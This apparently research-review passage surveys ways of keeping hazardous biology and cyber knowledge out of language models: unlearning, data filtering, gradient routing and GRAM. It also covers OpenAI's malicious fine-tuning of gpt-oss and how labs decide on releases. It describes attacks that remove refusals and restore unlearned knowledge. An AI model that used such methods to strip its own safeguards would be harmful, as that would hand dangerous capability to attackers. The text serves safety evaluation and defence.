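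Even so, 31.6% after relearning is much closer to guessing than the scores Deeb and Roger found for pretrained facts when they limited the damage to other knowledge. MMLU fell by less than half a point. The combined method also did well on the biology questions, where relearning brought the score only to 26.4%. The theory suggests that an obvious next attack is to train for much longer. Xiao and colleagues argue that the minor directions would resist even then, because the gradients along them average out. They did not test jailbreaks.

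They repeated their main comparison on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, so they have no evidence for models larger than 9 billion parameters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed gradient-based unlearning research up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

### Who ran the strongest tests

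Small teams outside the frontier labs did most of this work. Deeb was at Harvard and in the MATS program. Roger is affiliated with Anthropic, but he did the research at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. For each case, Deeb and Roger's attack took 12 fine-tuning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, one for each combination of six learning rates and two splits. Each run went through 628 short questions six times. The attack by Łucki and colleagues needed far less compute. Both teams needed access to model weights, and Li and colleagues had published theirs.

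A frontier lab could have added tests on larger models. Li and colleagues applied RMU to models as large as Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B, but the relearning attacks described here all used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might store knowledge in more places, making it harder to remove, or they might have more room to separate one subject from another, making it easier, and these experiments can't show which. For knowledge from pretraining, the experiments also lack a comparison with a model of the same size trained from scratch on filtered data, an approach that Deeb and Roger dismissed as impractical in 2024.

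## Filtering and removable modules: keeping knowledge out during pretraining

Training a model from scratch without the dangerous text is possible outside the frontier labs. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological weapons. If a model never learned a subject, a relearning attack has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the subject from the beginning.

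### Filtering whole documents

The filter first searched each pretraining document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then evaluate the content of the remaining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training because searching for words takes very little compute and the classifier processed only a small share of the data.

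The researchers tried a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main pretraining phase of 500 billion tokens, and 9.36% from a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialized text. The weak filter was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The researchers replaced those with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, so that the model still trained on about as much science.

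Much of the lost text was probably harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that the filter had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, meaning it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At that precision, a filter that drops 8.42% of a collection loses about 4.7% of it unnecessarily. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary, the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, while the weak filter caused no notable loss.

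The team also had to fix the test of hazardous knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does.

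Filtering did better when the researchers attacked the weights. They fine-tuned each model on the biology forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. Łucki and colleagues had needed at most 31,000 tokens to undo RMU. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

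O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data on dangerous subjects to be harder to obtain than compute, but did not measure how much harder. Their models were also weak for their size. They stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so the experiment cannot show how well filtering would hold up in a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

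Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. In other studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents and won't learn it if they are removed, whereas it can be rude or overly compliant without any specific knowledge. They also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the documents made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

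### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if only one sentence is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, filtered individual tokens instead. Earlier results had suggested to them that models learn from fragments of documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English web pages that quoted French phrases. In Anthropic's 2023 influence-function study, influence varied greatly from token to token within a document.

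Their simpler version changes the training loss to

L = − Σ m_t log P(z_t | z_1, …, z_(t−1); θ),

where m_t is 0 for a filtered token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the filtered tokens as context, but training never teaches it to predict them. In the stricter version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each filtered token, so the model never reads it. Suppose an article about a town's history mentions the dose of a drug that its old hospital used. A document filter must either lose the article or keep the dose, but a token filter can hide the dose and keep the history.

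Nobody had labeled tokens in this way, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. They found about 600 features with medical descriptions and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any medical feature. Running the autoencoder over all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model.

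The models in this study were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and increased the data in proportion, so compute varied by at least a factor of 100. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute after document filtering and about 1/7,000 after token removal.

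Both gaps grew with model size, so filtering became more effective relative to what an unfiltered model would have learned. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little or nothing in other subjects.

Document filtering withstood fine-tuning less well than token removal. A 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to relearn medicine after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. That 1.5-fold advantage is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over post-training methods. The results are hard to compare because Rathi and Radford measured how well models predicted medical papers, not how many questions they answered, and medicine is broader than bioweapons research. For every method, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining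 compute.

A developer may still want a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject instead of inventing answers. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

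Labeling errors weaken all such filters. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more useful text.

### Gradient routing and SGTM

When hazardous text gets past a filter, the whole network can learn from it. Gradient routing limits this by controlling which parameters learn from which text. Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and others proposed it in 2024. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler also worked on *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a variant called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM).

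Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every transformer block for the subject to be removed. In the paper's largest test, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, and each group follows its own rule:

| Training text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
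| Labeled as the subject to remove | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes the knowledge stored in them. The rule for safe text prepares the network for this by training it without those parameters.

The 2024 version blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also disturbed the updates to other parameters. SGTM computes the full gradient first and then discards the part for the protected parameters.

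In practice, most of what a model learns from unlabeled text about the forbidden subject ends up in the reserved parameters, though the text can also update the protected ones. As a simplified example, suppose a reserved neuron and an ordinary neuron both feed into a prediction. Labeled biology text has already trained the reserved neuron to respond to biology, so on a new, unlabeled biology text its activation is 3, while the ordinary neuron's is 0.5. The gradient for each neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to its activation, and the resulting change in the prediction is proportional to the activation squared. The reserved neuron therefore contributes 9 parts of the improvement and the ordinary neuron 0.25, so deleting the reserved neuron removes about 97% of what the model learned from that text.

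Researchers call this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a 64-million-parameter model they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabeled text leaked, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

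They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Finally, they fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did:

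| Method | Biology tokens needed to regain the subject | Training efficiency, general knowledge | Training efficiency, neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | not given | not given |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 10% higher | 7% lower |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 15% higher | 67% lower |
| SGTM | 92 million | 6% lower | 38% lower |

A 6% lower efficiency means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 6% less compute. The filters raised efficiency on general knowledge because the researchers spent the same total compute on the remaining text.

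The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology text. Relearning the subject therefore took about two-thirds of that amount after SGTM, compared with about a tenth after RMU.

SGTM's model was slightly worse at general knowledge than either filtered model, which alone might slow relearning. To check, the researchers repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its general knowledge. In this comparison, SGTM's model resisted relearning for about as long as the weakly filtered one. SGTM's main advantage over filtering was therefore that it removed biology at least as thoroughly as the strict filter while doing less damage to neighboring subjects, though it used somewhat more compute.

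A developer might also want to keep the pre-deletion model for trusted users. With the default settings, that model was poor at biology, and an unfiltered model could have matched it with 85% less compute. Looser rules about which parameters could learn reduced this compute penalty to 30%. After the deletion, the model trained under the looser rules still had an 88% penalty on biology, so it had lost most of its knowledge of the subject.

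### GRAM: one removable module per subject

A vetted biology lab may need a model that knows virology, while a security team may need one that knows how cyberattacks work. With filtering, the developer has to train a separate model for each combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get all of these models from one training run. The company AE Studio published the paper in July in collaboration with Anthropic.

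GRAM adds several small MLP modules beside the main MLP in every transformer block, one for each subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = E_1(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in), summed over the added modules,

where E_1 is the main MLP, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations.

During training, a batch of virology text turns on the virology module along with the main network. The module always learns from the batch, and the main network learns from it with a probability that the developer chooses, which was one half in the main experiment. Raising this probability improves the model's knowledge of virology but leaves more of that knowledge in the model after the module is deleted. A batch of general text always updates the main network. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module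 is also on, so that the main network learns to work both with and without the modules.

To measure the results, Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. Let s(ℓ) be the training step at which its loss on a subject fell to ℓ. Then

compute ratio = s(loss of the model being tested) / s(final loss of the ordinary model).

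Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology text was 2.6 after 10,000 training steps, 2.3 after 50,000 and 2.2 after 100,000, when training ended. A GRAM model with a loss of 2.3 when its virology module is off would have a compute ratio of 0.5, because it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. A loss of 2.6 would give a ratio of 0.1. Comparing the losses directly could make the removal look trivial, since 2.3 is less than 5% above the final loss but corresponds to only half of the training.

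The first test used children's stories and a model with 26 million parameters. Stories about deadlines were one of the removable topics. With the deadline module off, the compute ratio on these stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without them. Both ratios are well above zero because much of what helps a model predict these stories is ordinary English. On the topics the researchers chose to keep, the average ratio was 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering.

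They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialized codebase. GRAM roughly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of their total training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as they did, while the unlearning method MaxEnt mostly failed. But the attacks used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

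A simpler method did about as well in this test. It trains the main model on filtered data and then fine-tunes a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better in two other experiments. When the researchers turned on all four modules at once, GRAM performed as well on virology as it did with one module, but combining the adapters made the other model worse in every category.

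The second experiment removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabeled text as general text, so the main network learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM trained on the unlabeled text with every module on. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. Absorption is the likely reason for GRAM's lower ratio, though the researchers have not tested this directly. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text. GRAM's behavior in that case is unknown.

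Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general language, which a filtered model also learns, while more of a large model's progress comes from the subject itself. They ran the two largest sizes only once. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and they note that in absolute terms larger models are still better at the subjects they are supposed to lack.

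Some subjects may also be impossible to separate. Virology depends on much of the same knowledge as the rest of biology, and in the Wikipedia test even the weak filter reduced training efficiency on neighboring subjects by 7%. Better labels or modules would not help if the harmless knowledge itself makes the dangerous use possible.

### How large the experiments were

| Method | Who ran it | Largest model | Largest fine-tuning attack |
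|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | EleutherAI, UK AI Security Institute, Oxford | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens |
| Token filtering | Anthropic, Stanford | 1.8 billion | Until the subject returned |
| SGTM | Anthropic fellows and others | 254 million | Until the subject returned, 92 million tokens |
| GRAM | AE Studio, Anthropic | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens |

O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote *Deep Ignorance* without a frontier lab, trained the largest models. They also used more compute. Each of their models took more than seven times as much as GRAM's largest, assuming that model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as GRAM's 800-million-parameter model was. The lab-linked papers added experiments at a series of model sizes and new ways of removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size and left experiments across sizes to future work.

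None of these experiments shows what happens inside a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale or in a production training pipeline. GRAM has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be." AE Studio, which developed GRAM, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

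Labs may already have better evidence about ordinary filtering. Several developers say they filter their pretraining data, but when O'Brien and colleagues published, none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), coauthor Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said the companies "are incredibly secretive" about this.

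### Knowledge that a model can look up or work out

A model that never learned virology can still answer questions about a virology paper if the text is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented the models from doing so, but no defense held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

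A model with a search tool can find such documents itself, and a sufficiently capable one might work out the missing knowledge from general science. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but they acknowledge that this trend could reverse beyond some size, as models learn from the few hazardous passages that slip through or from a few examples in a prompt.

A reader of the online announcement of GRAM asked whether it would still be useful once models can learn continually and re-derive whatever they lack. The reply, in the discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, was that the developer of a closed model can monitor what the model reads and flag it before any dangerous answer appears. Re-deriving a subject also takes more compute than remembering it, since the model may have to read millions of tokens first. Rathi and Radford add that a model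 without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring classifier much more to detect.

Filtering can make an imperfect monitor more useful, though it would be unnecessary with a perfect monitor, which could stop a model from using what it remembers as well as what it looks up. Suppose a monitor catches each suspicious passage half of the time, independently. An answer from memory that contains one such passage gets past the monitor 50% of the time. If filtering has removed that knowledge and the model needs ten suspicious passages to work out the same answer, it gets past only about 0.1% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true difference would be smaller.

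This defense does not work for open-weight models, because attackers run them on their own computers, where no developer is monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that an attacker with a search tool could read the results directly, so the model would add little. That argument gets weaker as models get better at interpreting what they find. O'Brien later worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the 2025 paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering." He now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models and urges their developers to invest in techniques that resist tampering.

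## gpt-oss: fine-tuning attacks in a release decision

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of their pretraining data and trained them to refuse dangerous requests. It acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could still fine-tune the models to cause harm, and that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after the release.

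Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then measured the result. The company calls this malicious fine-tuning and describes it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether the attacked model would reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm.

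### From cheap attacks to a worst-case estimate

By 2023, academic researchers had shown that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training with a little fine-tuning. Unlearning can be just as easy to undo. In experiments by Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmless biology texts restored most of the hazardous knowledge that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. A developer who reports only how often an open-weight model refuses is therefore measuring a behavior that an attacker can remove.

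A model's capabilities after a fine-tuning attack are harder to predict from small experiments. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much more dangerous Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, became without their safeguards. The increase was greater in larger models.

An attacker also has to keep the model useful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines two losses. Harmful loss measures how badly the model predicts answers that fulfill harmful requests, and capability loss measures how badly it does on ordinary tasks. A successful attack lowers harmful loss without raising capability loss much. A defense works if it stops harmful loss from falling or makes capability loss rise with the attack, for example by making the model incoherent whenever someone trains it on harmful answers.

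OpenAI met both conditions by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests in an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, held up. The company then trained separate versions for the two areas:

- **Biology.** The model learned to search the web while it reasoned, and trained on public datasets and material developed with experts. OpenAI added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts.
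- **Cybersecurity.** The model practiced on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It worked in a terminal with standard security tools. It could also browse the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions.

OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a large compute budget, good training software and the ability to collect specialized data. Its definition of High for biology concerns meaningful help for novices in creating known biological threats, and this attacker is far more capable than a novice. The assumption still makes sense for an open-weight model, because one expert could fine-tune the model and post the result for novices to download.

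Reinforcement learning and removing refusals were both established techniques. OpenAI added the software it used to train its reasoning models, unpublished data, and a much stronger attack than academics had tried.

### Comparing the attacked model with o3

OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both areas, so it used o3 as a yardstick. The company published most of its biology scores as charts. Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives these percentages:

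| Test | gpt-oss before the attack | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | Best other open model | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 |

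OpenAI reports a different result for the first row, with the attacked model one point ahead of o3. Either way, the two models are nearly tied there and on the long answers. On the two protocol tests, the attacked model scored 11 and 6.5 points below o3, and neither model reached the expert baselines of 54% and 36.4%.

The specialized biology training, the hardest part for an outsider to copy, added only 0.3 to 4.6 points. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which a small team could also do. The biology training may have added little because gpt-oss was near its limit, or because OpenAI's training data were inadequate. OpenAI acknowledged that its datasets were small, that the model's tools were simple and that further pretraining on the missing biology might have helped.

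OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities that had seen about twice as much biology in pretraining. Once neither model refused, they scored about the same on biology. The filter on gpt-oss's pretraining data had therefore made little difference, unlike the much stricter one in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI took this as a sign that attackers might not gain much by adding the filtered biology data back, though it did not test this.

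SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests. On automated tests, the attacked model on average scored about the same as o3 and, with browsing, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. A broader assessment that included manual red-teaming placed it below o3 in reliability and depth.

### Little gain in cybersecurity

OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of training and counted one as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. Training raised the score by an amount within the margin of error and left it 3 points below o3's. The model already attempted these tasks without refusing, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

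A harder test required the model to carry out a whole attack on each of five simulated computer networks. No model completed any of the attacks unaided. According to OpenAI's model card, no model succeeded even with hints, but the paper implies that some did.

An attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also estimated the effect of more attempts. It fitted the formula

success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

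where p is the chance of success on one try and α accounts for related failures. When α is 1, this is the formula for independent attempts. For example, suppose p is 30% and α is 0.25. Sixteen tries are then worth only two independent ones, and the chance of success is 51% instead of more than 99%. From its data, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but many failed attempts on a live system could expose the attacker.

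### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. This question is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If models that attackers can already download do nearly as well on dangerous tasks, releasing another one helps attackers little, even if the new model is dangerous in absolute terms.

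OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them came close to the attacked gpt-oss. In the table, the best of the three on each test was 1.1 points behind on tacit knowledge, 4.4 and 7.3 points behind on the two protocol tests, and 5.3 points ahead on long answers. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI found that even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than the other models, so the argument is weaker for the skill OpenAI considered hardest.

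OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but did not do the same for the rival models in its main tests. The rivals' worst-case scores are probably higher than the ones it measured, which would shrink gpt-oss's lead and strengthen the case for release.

Small increments can add up. If each new model scores 3 points above the best existing one, ten releases raise the best score by 30 points, and every developer can truthfully call its contribution small. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. A fixed threshold such as High addresses the problem because it does not rise with each release.

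The conclusion also depends on when the developer makes the comparison. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main baseline, and SecureBio found the attacked gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI concluded that they had caught up. The same model would have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier. The decision therefore rested partly on which models other companies had released, and gpt-oss became part of the baseline for later releases.

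Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. For an attacker with one GPU, gpt-oss may add more capability than the scores suggest. OpenAI listed ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors it had not measured, but still judged the marginal risk to be small.

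### The internal and outside reviews

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model needed more safety tests before release, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the malicious fine-tuning and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after an attack that used the company's own training software.

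Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, results from the same attack on o4-mini and an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI ran the attack on gpt-oss after receiving their advice, so the reviewers could influence it.

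METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA is reliable | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran all the models |
| Train on tasks more like ProtocolQA | Added the exercises in finding protocol errors |
| Show how scores change with more attempts | Published the results |
| State the attacker's assumed compute, skill and data | Defined the attacker in the paper |
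| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results with only the refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for High | Explained why it kept ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. In total, OpenAI received 22 recommendations from its reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. It counted 9 of METR's 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to 8. One urgent request OpenAI declined was to let the model choose among several possible next steps in every test, because it had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from more.

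The missing criteria matter because o3 was close to the High threshold. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The conclusion that a model weaker than o3 must be below High therefore depends heavily on one test and on how OpenAI weighs it. OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds but did not share them or explain how it had set them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to High.

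METR's task was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether the reasons behind the thresholds were valid. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the improved weights.

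METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that allowed OpenAI to review its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI stated at the time that the results had contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. A High rating would have called for safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, which OpenAI could not have kept in place on other people's computers. The test could have blocked the release, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of where the threshold was.

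### Since the release

Attackers quickly confirmed that gpt-oss's refusals are easy to remove, as academics had predicted and OpenAI had found in its experiment. Hundreds of versions without safety guardrails have appeared since the release, according to the European think tank CFG. These versions do not test OpenAI's estimate of what further training could achieve. OpenAI has not released the models its attacks produced, so an outside team would have to repeat the training to challenge that estimate.

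Stronger defenses might make such training harder, but *A Few Steps Further* finds that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode when the attacker keeps training. The effects of data filtering may also fail to survive fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) finds this for protein models, although filtering was otherwise effective and selective.

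OpenAI has had few occasions to repeat the procedure. Later in 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text using a developer's safety policy. They are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. The company's list of releases from July 9 to November 4, 2026, includes no new open-weight model.

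Other developers can choose their own tests. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready for it (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). It uses staged releases to give defenders time to prepare. Ecosystem readiness differs from marginal risk because the existence of similar models does not show that defenders can cope with them.

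AISI recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models so they can estimate the worst case under adversarial fine-tuning. CFG objects that release decisions still depend on each developer's judgment, without shared standards. A developer may therefore run a weaker attack than OpenAI's, or none.

The gpt-oss estimate may also be out of date. OpenAI used o3 to create the protocol exercises, and an attacker can now use much stronger models to prepare training data for the same weights. In August 2025, OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 2026 its Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High. Better training data might not improve gpt-oss much in cybersecurity, because most of its failures there were general ones, but the 2025 experiment did not test this. *Beyond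 the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button," so a higher estimate today could inform later releases but would not allow OpenAI to reverse this one.

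## Where these methods enter other release decisions

Most safety methods have less influence on a release than the fine-tuning attack on gpt-oss did. A method can have one of four roles, and some methods have more than one:

- It can produce a result that blocks a release, as malicious fine-tuning could have done for gpt-oss.
- It can supply material for training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks before releasing it.
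- It can produce a figure that the developer reports without tying it to the decision. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests on Claude Mythos Preview are an example.
- It can remain research. Anthropic has not used GRAM, the method of removable modules, in any Claude model.

### The model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

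This is the clearest public case of a lab withholding a model from general release because of test results. The tests measured what the model could do, and Anthropic does not credit influence functions, sparse autoencoders or prompt-injection tests with any part in the decision. The company states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for catastrophic risks, so its rules would have allowed a general release.

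In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class for general use. The company now offers each such model in two forms with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users. Anthropic credits Fable's safeguards with making general access possible (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

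Attacks on the safeguards therefore matter more to the release than attacks on the bare model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. But the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block more than strictly necessary while it worked to make them more robust, and accepted that they would stop some harmless requests.

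### What the system cards count as evidence

Anthropic's cards are long, and the methods appear in different places in each. The section numbers for the November card come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card.

| System card | Attack tests | Analysis of the model's internals | Stated grounds for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Pages 232–235 | Pages 113–144 | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws |
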